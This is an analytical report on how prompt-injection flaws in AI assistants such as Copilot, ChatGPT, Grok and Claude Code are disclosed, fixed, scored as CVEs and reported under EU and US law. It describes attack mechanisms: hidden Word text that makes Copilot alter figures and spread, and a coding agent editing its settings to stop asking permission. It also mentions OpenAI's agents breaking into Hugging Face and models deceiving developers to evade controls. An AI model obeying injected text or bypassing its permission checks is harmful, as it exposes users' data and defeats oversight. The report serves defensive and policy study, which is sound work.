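Vendors can fairly reply that some researchers exaggerate, and some people outside the dispute agree. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), published by Office 365 for IT Pros, expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped. But it calls a report from Zenity Labs "sobering". Zenity had built a copy of an agent that Microsoft presented as a flagship example, and a single email got the copy to send customer data to an attacker.

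### Fixes that stop one wording

After a vendor accepts a report, it decides what to fix. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, reported a flaw in Copilot for Word to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. Hidden text in one document could make Copilot alter a new document and copy the hidden text into it. The new document could then infect others. In his demonstration, Copilot quietly halved the figures in a financial report.

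iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes what followed. In early April, Microsoft released a new editing feature, and Måløy's original wording stopped working. He reworded it, and it worked again. Microsoft opened a second case the day after he reported this. On 14 July, it upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. By the next day, Måløy had got the attack working even with the newer GPT-5.6.

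Måløy praised Microsoft's engagement, and nothing suggests that the company was idle. But although a vendor can easily test whether the reported text still works, it can never test every rewording. Måløy argues that a model has to read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the document has already influenced it. He also argues that a separate filter would need to be about as capable as the model it protects. This second claim seems too strong, since a filter has a much narrower job, but Microsoft's experience over those four months is consistent with it.

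Some of Måløy's other findings were easier to deal with. One let a web page plant a false memory in Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it for every customer with no action needed on their part. Another, CVE-2026-55145, let an outside email make Outlook's Copilot change meeting times in a daily summary or put internal material into replies to the attacker. Microsoft's fix for this flaw works only for organisations that have switched on Outlook's label for external senders.

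A fix may also leave earlier damage in place. The security company Varonis found a similar memory flaw in Copilot, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* quotes its warning that a planted instruction survives password changes and device re-enrolment. Blocking new instructions would not remove old ones, nor would it remove the hidden text from Word documents that already contain it.

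Flaws shared by many products are especially awkward to report through a process that assumes one vendor. In the summer of 2026, researchers told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about a way to steal their models' private reasoning. All three companies sent this reasoning to customers' software in encrypted form, and every model in a family used the same key. The researchers could feed a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weak one and get it to write out the contents. All three companies acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working, as Willison noted. Private reports were enough because each company could change its own servers.

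Måløy's flaw, by contrast, allows a class of attack that Malwarebytes (2026) says has no complete mitigation in comparable products, and it could affect any company whose assistant reads one document and writes another. No researcher can warn all of these companies privately, and a public warning also informs attackers.

### What the bounties cover

A bounty program's scope often determines in advance whether the vendor will treat an injection as a security flaw. Program rules change frequently, so the dates in this table matter.

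| Vendor | Injections accepted | Excluded or treated separately |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety bounty opened March 2026 | An outsider's text makes a victim's agent leak data or take a harmful action, at least half the time | Jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, as clarified October 2025 | An injection that sends out a user's data | Jailbreaks, which have had their own program |
| Google, AI rules of October 2025 | An injection that leaks sensitive data or changes a victim's account or devices | Jailbreaks, and injections that only change the answers in the user's own session |
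| Microsoft, criteria applied to Copilot | An injection that crosses a security boundary, such as reaching another user's data | Effects limited to the user's own session |

All four companies care mainly about whether the attack hurts someone other than the attacker, which matches the CVE Program's emphasis on security impact. Only OpenAI has a published success rate. Microsoft brought all its online services into scope by default in December 2025.

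It can be hard to tell whether a new report describes a security flaw or a model safety issue. In October 2025, Rehberger showed that a prompt injection could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account. The bounty program closed his report within about an hour as a model safety issue. Anthropic later told him that such leaks were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake.

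A narrow scope can also keep useful information from a vendor. Adversa AI says it did not tell Google about its Gemini technique because Google treats jailbreaks as out of scope. It had used the technique only to obtain forbidden content and Gemini's system instructions, so it read the rules correctly. But the same basic method was used to steal users' data from Grok, so Google's security team would presumably have wanted to hear about the technique before it appeared in a blog post.

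Bounties usually reward only the first person to report a flaw, and duplicate reports are especially likely with prompt injection because so many people try the same few tricks. Vendors may also say they found a flaw first, as Anthropic did about the one exploited by Ayush Paul's chain of links, but outsiders cannot check such a claim. A vendor could make it more credible by recording its internal findings with a date that a third party can verify.

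### When a flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program leaves most decisions about identifiers to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which are usually the companies that make the affected products. Microsoft and OpenAI are both CNAs, so each makes the initial decision about whether a flaw in its own chatbot gets an identifier.

For most of the CVE program's history, flaws in online services seldom received a CVE. Vendors used CVEs to tell customers to install an update, and customers don't install updates to a service that runs on the vendor's computers. Microsoft (2022) explained that customers almost always had to act when it issued a CVE. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft changed this policy and promised CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services even if customers didn't need to do anything. It added a label to these entries so that administrators could filter them out.

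The policy followed a change in the program's rules. A CNA should now publish a flaw and assign it a CVE if the flaw could cause significant harm *or* if someone other than the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. Microsoft emphasized the "or" because it means a serious flaw should get a CVE even after the vendor has quietly fixed it.

Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had already fixed EchoLeak and that customers did not need to do anything. Under the old practice, the flaw might well have had no identifier, but Microsoft assigned it one. It also assigned one, CVE-2026-24299, to a chain of Copilot flaws that Rehberger had reported in 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

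A public record is useful even when there is nothing to install. A customer may want to check whether data leaked before the fix, and a buyer may want to know what sort of mistakes a vendor makes. But the rule is only a recommendation, and the vendor usually judges whether the potential harm is significant.

Under a policy published in November, OpenAI (2025) assigns CVEs to technical security flaws that outsiders find and that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. The policy excludes flaws that OpenAI finds through its normal internal checks. ZombieAgent seems to qualify, since an outsider found it and it exposed private data. OpenAI fixed it less than a month after publishing the policy, but Radware's account mentions no CVE. The Grok attack had no CVE when it became public. A search of the CVE list will therefore miss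 some of the best documented attacks on AI products.

The relevant CVE entries that exist take work to find. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort entries from 2021 to 2025 into ordinary software flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on the models themselves.

### Whether a gullible model is itself a vulnerability

Every language model is somewhat susceptible to prompt injection, and people disagree about whether that susceptibility should get its own CVE. NVIDIA argues that CVEs usually should not be assigned to models, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load and use them. The working group drafting the CVE Program's guidance on AI similarly told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications rather than in models.

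One vulnerability entry describes a flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, that let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue. The record, reproduced by CIRCL, lists the affected versions and gives the flaw a CVSS score of 6.4. An administrator can use it to check whether their version is affected and update. An entry saying that a popular model sometimes follows instructions from untrusted sources would be less useful, because it would apply to thousands of products, recommend no update and never be closed.

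Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that attacks on how models process information, such as poisoning their training data, are not conventional software flaws, fall outside the CVE system and need new arrangements for sharing information. A company that builds on a model needs to know about such weaknesses, and it will not learn about them from a CVE for someone else's application.

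For prompt injection, it is better to assign CVEs to applications than to models, because application developers can block a route for stolen data and announce when they have done so. But models differ greatly in how often prompt injection succeeds against them, and vendors control some of that difference. Published test results, with the number of attempts and the methods used, would give a buyer more information than a CVE identifier, which records only that the weakness exists.

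### Deadlines and publication

A researcher who has waited long enough can publish without the vendor's agreement. The customary limit is 90 days, though many researchers allow more.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Published | Time from report to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 | About five months |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | September 2025 | About three months |
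| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 104 days |
| Self-copying document, Copilot for Word | 6 March 2026 | Partial fixes in April and July; still working at publication | 28 July 2026 | 144 days |
| Encrypted instructions, Grok | 3 June 2026 | Still working at publication | 20 August 2026 | 78 days |

The ShadowLeak dates come from ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) gives the publication date of ZombieAgent.

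BugCrowd reproduced the ZombieAgent attack in four days, and OpenAI then took 77 days to fix the flaw. In late October, Radware asked for an update, and BugCrowd contacted OpenAI again. Users' mailboxes were therefore open to a known attack for almost three months, although OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak in about seven weeks.

The total delay is a poor measure of how well a vendor behaved. xAI had the shortest delay in the table, but after acknowledging Adversa AI's report it gave no timetable and did not answer two further messages in August. Adversa AI gave up waiting and published, and Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that Grok was still leaking data. The delay for the Word flaw reached 144 days because Måløy agreed to an extension while Microsoft kept trying to fix it. These five cases are also probably not typical, because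 researchers are less likely to write about flaws that vendors fix promptly and without argument.

Publishing an unfixed flaw is risky, but Måløy reasoned that organisations can take precautions if they know about it, whereas silence would leave them just as exposed and bring no benefit. According to CyberInsider (2026), he described the mechanism but withheld the exact wording. Adversa AI did much the same. Withholding the wording helps less than withholding details of a conventional flaw, because anyone who understands the mechanism can try their own wording, but it does slow down the least skilled attackers. Users cannot avoid a flaw they know nothing about, and The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* puts the number of paid Copilot seats at 30 million.

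### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Rehberger published a report of a flaw in an AI product almost every day and called the series the Month of AI Bugs. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) summarised the first 15 reports, which covered ten tools from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

The same mistakes recurred. ChatGPT loaded images from any address under a Microsoft domain where anybody can rent storage, so an attacker could rent some and read the logs. Claude Code asked the user before running most commands, but not before running a few harmless-looking network tools, which an attacker could use to send data out as part of the website name being looked up. GitHub Copilot could edit its own settings file, so injected instructions could make it stop asking for permission and then run any command the attacker chose. Rehberger also spent $500 testing Devin,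 a coding agent, and found it had no protection against injected commands.

Some vendors fixed the flaws, and the ones in Cursor and GitHub Copilot received CVEs. In what Willison called an alarming number of cases, the vendor had done nothing after 90 or 120 days. He noticed that in most of these cases, a fix would have made the tool much less useful. A vendor can easily stop an agent from editing its own settings, but customers buy coding agents to run commands and use the internet, so those abilities are much harder to block.

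That explains the vendors' inaction better than carelessness does, but it is a weak excuse. A company that cannot remove a risk can still warn its customers, limit what the agent can reach by default and answer the person who reported it. The series also showed that this work depends heavily on a few individuals. One researcher with a blog compared ten tools, in work that no vendor had a reason to publish and no bounty program would have commissioned.

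### A proposal for reporting flaws of every kind

Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The researchers, who include specialists in security, machine learning and law, argue that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind that for software. Their definition of a flaw covers security vulnerabilities as well as other problems, such as a model giving dangerous advice or treating some groups of people unfairly.

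Under one proposal, researchers would use a standard report form that identifies the system tested, explains how to reproduce the problem and says which policy it violates. Vendors would accept reports about the full range of flaws and offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company likely to have the same flaw.

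A centre with a list of contacts would help most with prompt injection. Måløy had no practical way to warn every maker of a document assistant, but such a centre could have warned them before he published. However, a secret is more likely to leak as more companies learn it, and when nobody can fully fix a flaw, there is no obvious date to make it public.

A wider scope also has drawbacks. Participants in the CVE Program's forum were already struggling with the number of reports about conventional flaws. If the same staff also had to handle every complaint about a biased or mistaken answer, they might take longer to notice a flaw that lets an attacker steal someone's email. A standard form would make genuine reports quicker to check, but people could still use language models to generate false ones. Vendors would probably need separate queues for security flaws and everything else, which is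 roughly what OpenAI created when it opened a safety bounty alongside its security bounty.

Parts of the proposal have made progress. In January 2026, HackerOne published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its customers can adopt. OpenAI's safety bounty covers some kinds of misuse that are not conventional vulnerabilities, although it still excludes jailbreaks. The nearest equivalent to the proposed coordinating body is CERT/CC, a long-established centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps when a software flaw affects many vendors. It did on a small scale what Longpre and colleagues want a dedicated body to do routinely when it published a notice in April 2025 about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies.

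## When the law requires an incident to be reported

Vendors can choose whether to run a bounty program or publish a flaw, but some incidents trigger a legal duty to report. None of the main laws in Europe and the United States deals specifically with attacks on LLM-integrated applications. Each has another purpose, such as protecting personal data or informing investors, and one incident can trigger several of them or none. These were the main duties in December 2026:

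| Law | Trigger | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organisation responsible for the data, to a data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible | No, but the people affected must hear if the risk to them is high |
| Securities rules, US | A cyber incident that is material to investors | A listed company, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Yes |
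| Cyber Resilience Act, EU: exploited flaws | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used a flaw in a product | The manufacturer, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, and a final report 14 days after a remedy | No, but affected users must hear |
| Cyber Resilience Act, EU: severe incidents | An event that threatens important data or functions, or that could introduce malicious code | As above | 24 hours, 72 hours, and a final report a month after the 72-hour one | No, but affected users must hear |
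| AI Act, EU: general-purpose models | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | The model's developer, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | No |
| AI Act, EU: high-risk systems | A serious incident | The system's provider, to a national authority or the AI Office | Usually 15 days, but postponed in practice to December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| SB 53, California | A "critical safety incident" | The developer of a very large model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, apart from anonymised yearly totals |

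### Personal data

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to personal data being lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. A fault like the ChatGPT caching bug can qualify, because the definition does not require an attacker.

The law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. A company that buys an email assistant for its staff is usually the controller, and the vendor is the processor. Under GDPR.eu's *Art. 33 GDPR*, only the controller reports to the authority. The vendor must tell the controller "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in hours for doing so.

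A controller must tell the authority about a breach that puts people at risk, and must also tell those people if the risk is high, according to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*. It must keep a record of breaches that it does not report. A controller can't wait until it understands everything before it reports. In *Notification of data breaches*, the Greek data protection authority (HDPA) asks for the cause, the consequences and the kinds of people affected, but a controller can send an incomplete notice and add the rest later.

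The GDPR does not make these notices public, but some American states publish breach notices, which is how the number of people affected by the Instagram takeovers became known.

### Listed companies

The SEC's rule, adopted in 2023, is the only one in the table that automatically produces a public document. A company must describe a material incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four-day deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material. That decision could come weeks after the break-in, although the company must make it "without unreasonable delay", according to the law firm Cooley. The company can postpone the filing if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

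The filing describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. According to JD Supra, the company should leave out technical details if disclosing them would make the problem harder to fix.

An 8-K may report an incident that isn't material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents, according to Loeb & Loeb. Greenberg Traurig (2025) found that companies increasingly report other incidents under Item 8.01, which is voluntary. A privately owned AI startup has no duty to file an 8-K, however serious the breach.

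### Products with exploited flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Most of its other requirements start on 11 December 2027. The reporting duties also cover products that were on sale before either date, according to Jones Day (2026).

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, under the definition reproduced in Springlex (2026). A researcher's demonstration or a rumour is not enough, as with CISA's catalogue. A customer's complaint or a news story can start the manufacturer's 24-hour reporting period, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

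The definition of a severe incident is broader. In the official text on EUR-Lex, an event can qualify if it is "capable of" leading to malicious code in a product or on a user's systems. The manufacturer must tell affected users about exploited flaws and severe incidents, and about any steps they can take to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is slow to do so, the national response team can tell users instead.

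The Act's coverage of AI applications is less clear. It applies to hardware and software products, and according to cyberresilienceact.eu, the definition includes a product's "remote data processing". An installed coding tool is clearly a product, and if an assistant has a phone or desktop app, the Act probably covers the servers behind it too. An assistant available only through a website may fall outside the Act, though other EU security rules may apply.

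### Laws on AI itself

The EU's AI Act sets different rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to another note from Cooley. Developers of the most capable of these models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a large leak of conversations could arguably qualify.

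High-risk systems are those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment. A hiring chatbot like McHire's might qualify, but an ordinary email assistant would not. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

The amending law, also on EUR-Lex, postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not the article on reporting serious incidents. Read literally, that article has applied since August 2026. But it places the duty to report on providers of high-risk systems, so it has little effect until the classification rules apply, and Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the delayed duties. Once the duty takes effect, a company that makes both the model and the application will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national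 authority, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LegiScan's *Bill Text* gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
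- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A prompt injection that empties a thousand mailboxes would not qualify. Even the theft of a leading model's weights qualifies only if someone is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody and, as far as anyone knows, cost far less than $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. Whether it does would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just broke through its controls, and on how dangerous the state considered their actions.

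New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it required no reports in December 2026. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. None of the laws described here clearly requires a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system to tell the victim. The law that Australia promised after the Medicare breach is meant to add that requirement there.

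### Three invented cases

Suppose a company listed on an American stock exchange sells two products in the EU and the United States: an AI assistant with a desktop app, and a coding tool. It builds on other companies' models and does not train its own.

In the first case, a researcher shows that hidden text in a document could make the assistant leak files. The company fixes the flaw and confirms from its logs that nobody else had used it. In the second, an attacker uses an email to make the assistant send them 400 emails belonging to one customer, a law firm in Dublin. In the third, someone uses a stolen publishing token to release an altered version of the coding tool, which copies passwords from 5,000 machines.

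| Duty | Fixed flaw | One customer's emails | Altered coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | None | The vendor tells the law firm, which tells the Irish authority and probably the people named in the emails | Each affected organisation checks whether the theft exposed personal data |
| SEC rules | None | Probably none | A public filing if the incident is material |
| Cyber Resilience Act | None | The vendor warns the authorities within 24 hours and tells the law firm | The vendor warns the authorities within 24 hours and tells affected users |
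| AI Act and SB 53 | None | None | None |
| Can it lawfully stay private? | Yes | Yes, as far as the general public is concerned | Only if it is not material, and hardly in practice |

The fixed flaw resembles EchoLeak, which Microsoft chose to publish. TechTarget reports that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require companies to report flaws patched before anyone exploits them. The other laws require a report only when an actual event has occurred, and none did here. The company may still report the flaw to the authorities voluntarily, but from December 2027 manufacturers will have to publish information about the flaws that their security updates fix.

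This result depends on the logs. The duties in the table mostly start when a company becomes aware of something, and a company that keeps no record of what its assistant read and sent will find no sign of exploitation. The law therefore gives vendors less reason to keep good records than one might hope, although poor security can violate other parts of the GDPR.

The theft of the emails is clearly a personal data breach. An attacker has them, so the law firm could hardly claim that there was no risk, and legal correspondence is often sensitive enough to make the risk high. The firm's 72 hours start when it learns of the breach, so a vendor that is slow to tell the firm would delay the notice to the authority and to the firm's clients.

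Under the Cyber Resilience Act, one victim is enough to require a report. The vendor might argue, as ServiceNow did about its agents, that the assistant worked as designed and contained no vulnerability. That defence would be weak, because the Act defines a vulnerability to include a susceptibility as well as a flaw. The theft of one firm's emails is unlikely to be material to the vendor's investors unless the news would drive away many other customers. The law firm, its clients and two sets of authorities would therefore know about the theft, but nobody would have to tell the public.

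In the coding tool case, the attacker used a stolen token, so the tool may have no flaw to report. The vendor must still report the attack as a severe incident because malicious code ran on users' machines. The altered version of Cline installed only legitimate software, but a similar release today would probably also count as a severe incident, since the attacker could have included anything. The second compromise of LiteLLM, in October 2026, came about six weeks after the reporting duty began. It looks like a reportable severe incident if the project counts as a manufacturer, but any report would have been confidential.

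Open-source projects have lighter duties. An organisation that supports one without selling it, which the Act calls a steward, must report severe incidents only if they affect the systems it provides for developing the software. Volunteers who only contribute code do not count as manufacturers.

In practice, the vendor could not keep the altered tool secret, because it would have to tell the owners of thousands of machines, and one of them would surely post the message online. The national response team can also inform the public, or require the vendor to do so, if this would help limit the damage or otherwise serve the public interest.

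### Reporting to an authority and telling the public

An authority that receives a report can investigate, warn its counterparts and check that the company is fixing the problem. A notice to affected users lets them change their passwords or look for signs of theft. Publication also reaches buyers choosing a product, other vendors with the same weakness, and people the company cannot identify.

The case for confidentiality is strongest in the first few days. An early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act often describes a flaw that attackers are using and nobody has fixed, so publishing it would help more of them exploit it. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* points out that the collected reports will be an extraordinary target. For this reason, a national team can sometimes delay sharing a report even with its counterparts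 in other countries. Companies also know little after 24 hours and may get things wrong. They will probably be more candid if their reports are not made public immediately, and under the Act, reporting alone does not increase their liability.

These reasons weaken once a remedy exists. According to JD Supra, the SEC justified its rule by arguing that existing requirements did not produce consistent and informative disclosure. Companies have an obvious reason to keep incidents quiet when they can, and outsiders can't judge whether a regulator is doing its job if they never see the reports it receives. The SEC's rule also shows that a company can disclose an incident without disclosing how it was carried out.

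The best arrangement is probably an immediate confidential report, a prompt notice to everyone affected, and a public account later. For most software, the public account can wait until the flaw is fixed. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a vendor could use that as an excuse never to publish. A deadline would work better, such as the 90 days researchers usually allow, and the account could leave out the exact wording of the attack.

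Current law provides little of this delayed publication. ENISA adds a reported flaw to the European vulnerability database only once a remedy is available and the manufacturer agrees. It must also report on trends every two years, but the first report is not due until September 2028 and goes to a group of national authorities. In California, developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents through a confidential portal that Cal OES runs under the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will be anonymised, and it will not include thefts like the one from the Dublin law firm, because SB 53 defines critical safety incidents so narrowly.

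## Whether a serious attack would appear in the public record

Since major attacks on AI applications seem to be rare, it is tempting to conclude that the danger is small. The argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody has reported a major attack of this kind.
2. If a major attack had happened, somebody would have reported it.
3. Attackers have had the means and the motive to carry one out.
4. So the danger is small.

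The first two claims together imply that no major attack has happened. The argument also depends on the claim about attackers, because a lack of attacks would mean little if nobody had been able or willing to try.

### What nobody has reported

*Position* (2024), a paper on how to record AI security incidents, makes an early version of the first claim. It says that such incidents "seem not to occur widely" and gives this as a reason to start collecting reports early.

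The claim is false if it covers every attack on an LLM-integrated application, because the Instagram takeovers and the thefts through the Drift chatbot were both large. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, also cites an attack that fooled a facial-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority and caused losses of over $77 million, though that system was not a language model.

Vulnerabilities, demonstrations and attempted prompt injections are plentiful, but no well-documented public case combines an identified victim, a large loss and good evidence that injected text was the cause. The attack on Cline comes closest, but it did little harm and the evidence for the injection's role is circumstantial.

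Narrowing the first claim in this way also narrows the conclusion. Even if the argument is sound, it does not apply to stolen tokens or missing permission checks, which have already done more confirmed damage than prompt injection.

### What the databases include and miss

Suppose an attacker's email makes a company's assistant send out a confidential forecast. The company notices and tells the vendor, the vendor blocks the leak, and neither of them tells the public. Six public collections might be expected to contain an incident like this:

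| Collection | What it includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Specific events in which an AI system reportedly contributed to harm or near harm | Events with no public source and, by default, demonstrations |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards described in news articles | Events that the press does not cover |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies | Incidents that nobody publishes or submits |
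| CVE list | Flaws in particular products | Thefts, and many flaws in online services |
| CISA's catalogue | CVEs that attackers have used | Attacks that do not involve a CVE |
| GitHub advisories | Flaws in open-source packages | Most flaws in closed products such as ChatGPT |

None of them would record the theft of the forecast. The vendor might publish a CVE for the flaw, but the entry would not need to mention the victim.

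The AI Incident Database is the most obvious place to look for records of harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the database gained 279 incidents in part of 2025. Many of these are probably not security incidents, since the database also covers subjects such as deepfakes and car crashes. Atherton and McGregor, who wrote its editorial guide, warn that it probably over-represents spectacular events, prominent companies and English-language stories, and under-represents harms inside private organisations. They also say that a lack of records for a country or sector does not show that no incidents occurred there.

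A record can also make an uncertain cause look more certain. According to the AI Incident Database entry for Cline, someone "reportedly exploited prompt injection" to obtain the publishing credentials. The wording is suitably cautious, but a researcher who only counts entries would lose that caveat. The OECD builds its monitor from news articles, so it depends on what reporters find and repeats their mistakes.

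MITRE ATLAS catalogues attack methods more than it records victims. CTID (2024), the MITRE research centre that helps develop it, says its case studies include realistic exercises by security teams as well as real attacks. The September 2025 version has 112 techniques and sub-techniques but only 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). That version also introduced a rating for the evidence behind each technique. The lowest rating, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research setting.

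*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that contributed more than 20 case studies, some of which may be among those 33. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has a process for analysing major incidents quickly, so a widely publicised attack would probably appear there soon. Somebody would have to make the attack public first.

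*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on AI tools that search for software flaws, reports 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. These figures count the flaws that people found and published, so they are weak evidence of how many attacks took place. The typical delay between a flaw's CVE record and its listing in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws barely changed.

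Lbath and colleagues suggest that this may be because defenders have kept up with the extra flaws, or because attackers are not yet using AI tools at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. The records do not show which explanation is right. They study AI as a tool for attackers rather than a target, but a lack of recorded prompt injection attacks is ambiguous in the same way.

### A closer look at 295 advisories

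GitHub publishes advisories about flaws in open-source packages. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) covers advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. The researchers had to search for words such as "gpt" and "langchain", because an advisory has no field for whether a language model is involved. They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. After checking each package by hand, they excluded 35 advisories for packages that had little to do with language models.

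From the remaining 260, they chose 100 at random. Two researchers independently classified each one using OWASP's list of ten risks for LLM applications, and could give an advisory more than one label. The most common were:

- supply-chain risks, in 44 advisories
- excessive agency, meaning that the model had more freedom or more permissions than it should, in 20
- prompt injection, in 18

If the sample is representative, about 47 of the 260 advisories, give or take about 15, involved prompt injection. Published prompt injection flaws are therefore fairly common even in this one part of the software industry, though an advisory is not evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

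The study found no new kinds of coding mistake. In ten of the 18 prompt injection cases, the software also used the model's output unsafely. In ten, including some of the same cases, the model had excessive agency. Developers could probably have limited the damage in many of these cases without making the model any harder to fool.

The study also shows how a prompt injection can be hard to find in a database that contains it. One advisory concerned spacy-llm, a package for using language models to process text, and correctly classified the flaw as code injection. But that classification does not indicate that an attacker would exploit the flaw through the templates the package uses to build prompts, so a researcher who counted advisories by official category would miss the connection to prompt injection.

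Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that their keywords may have missed some advisories and that they did not include vendors' own notices. The dataset therefore leaves out the most worrying demonstrations, such as EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, which targeted closed products. It is good evidence about flaws in open-source tools, but it can't show how often criminals steal data through office assistants.

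### What company surveys add

Companies may tell a survey about incidents they would never make public. The best-known such survey is IBM's annual report on the cost of data breaches. According to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, the 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute conducted the research, and IBM sponsored and analysed it.

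IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports average losses of $5.89 million from prompt injection attacks and $6.07 million from attacks that reconstruct a model's training data from its answers. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. Taken literally, these figures contradict the claim that large losses from prompt injection are scarce.

The law firm Alston & Bird says that incidents involving AI models and applications rose from 13% to 21% in a year. If the 21% refers to all 602 organisations in IBM's study, it represents about 126 of them, and only some of those would have had a prompt injection. These are not the same as confirmed cases, because IBM does not name the companies and nobody outside the study can check what happened. The companies themselves may not know either, since many do not keep the records needed to prove an injection.

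IBM also seems to define an AI incident broadly. In the 2025 edition of its report, the most common cause was a compromised supplier, including apps and plug-ins, at 30% (ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*). The theft of Drift's tokens might well count as an AI incident under that definition.

The headlines can also mislead. IBM said in a press release that more than 20% of organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications, but the sample included only organisations that had already had some kind of breach, so the share of all companies would be much lower. It also said that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", which mostly means that attackers used deepfakes and AI-written malware. Those attacks need not involve an AI application on the victim's side.

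IBM sells security services, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that security teams use the report to justify their budgets. Both facts give people a reason to repeat the figures without much scrutiny, though neither makes the figures wrong.

If the figures in IBM's survey are right, some companies have lost millions of dollars to prompt injection without the public being able to identify a single case, which would mean that major attacks do not reliably become public. If the figures are wrong, they are no use for estimating the losses.

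### The chance of hearing nothing

The public learns that an attack was a prompt injection only if someone detects it, traces it to the AI application and publishes the finding. Let *d* be the chance that someone detects the attack, *t* the chance that they then trace it, and *p* the chance that they then publish it. The chance of a public report, *r*, is:

r = d × t × p

If there are *N* independent attacks with the same *r*, the chance that none of them leads to a report is:

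(1 − r)^N

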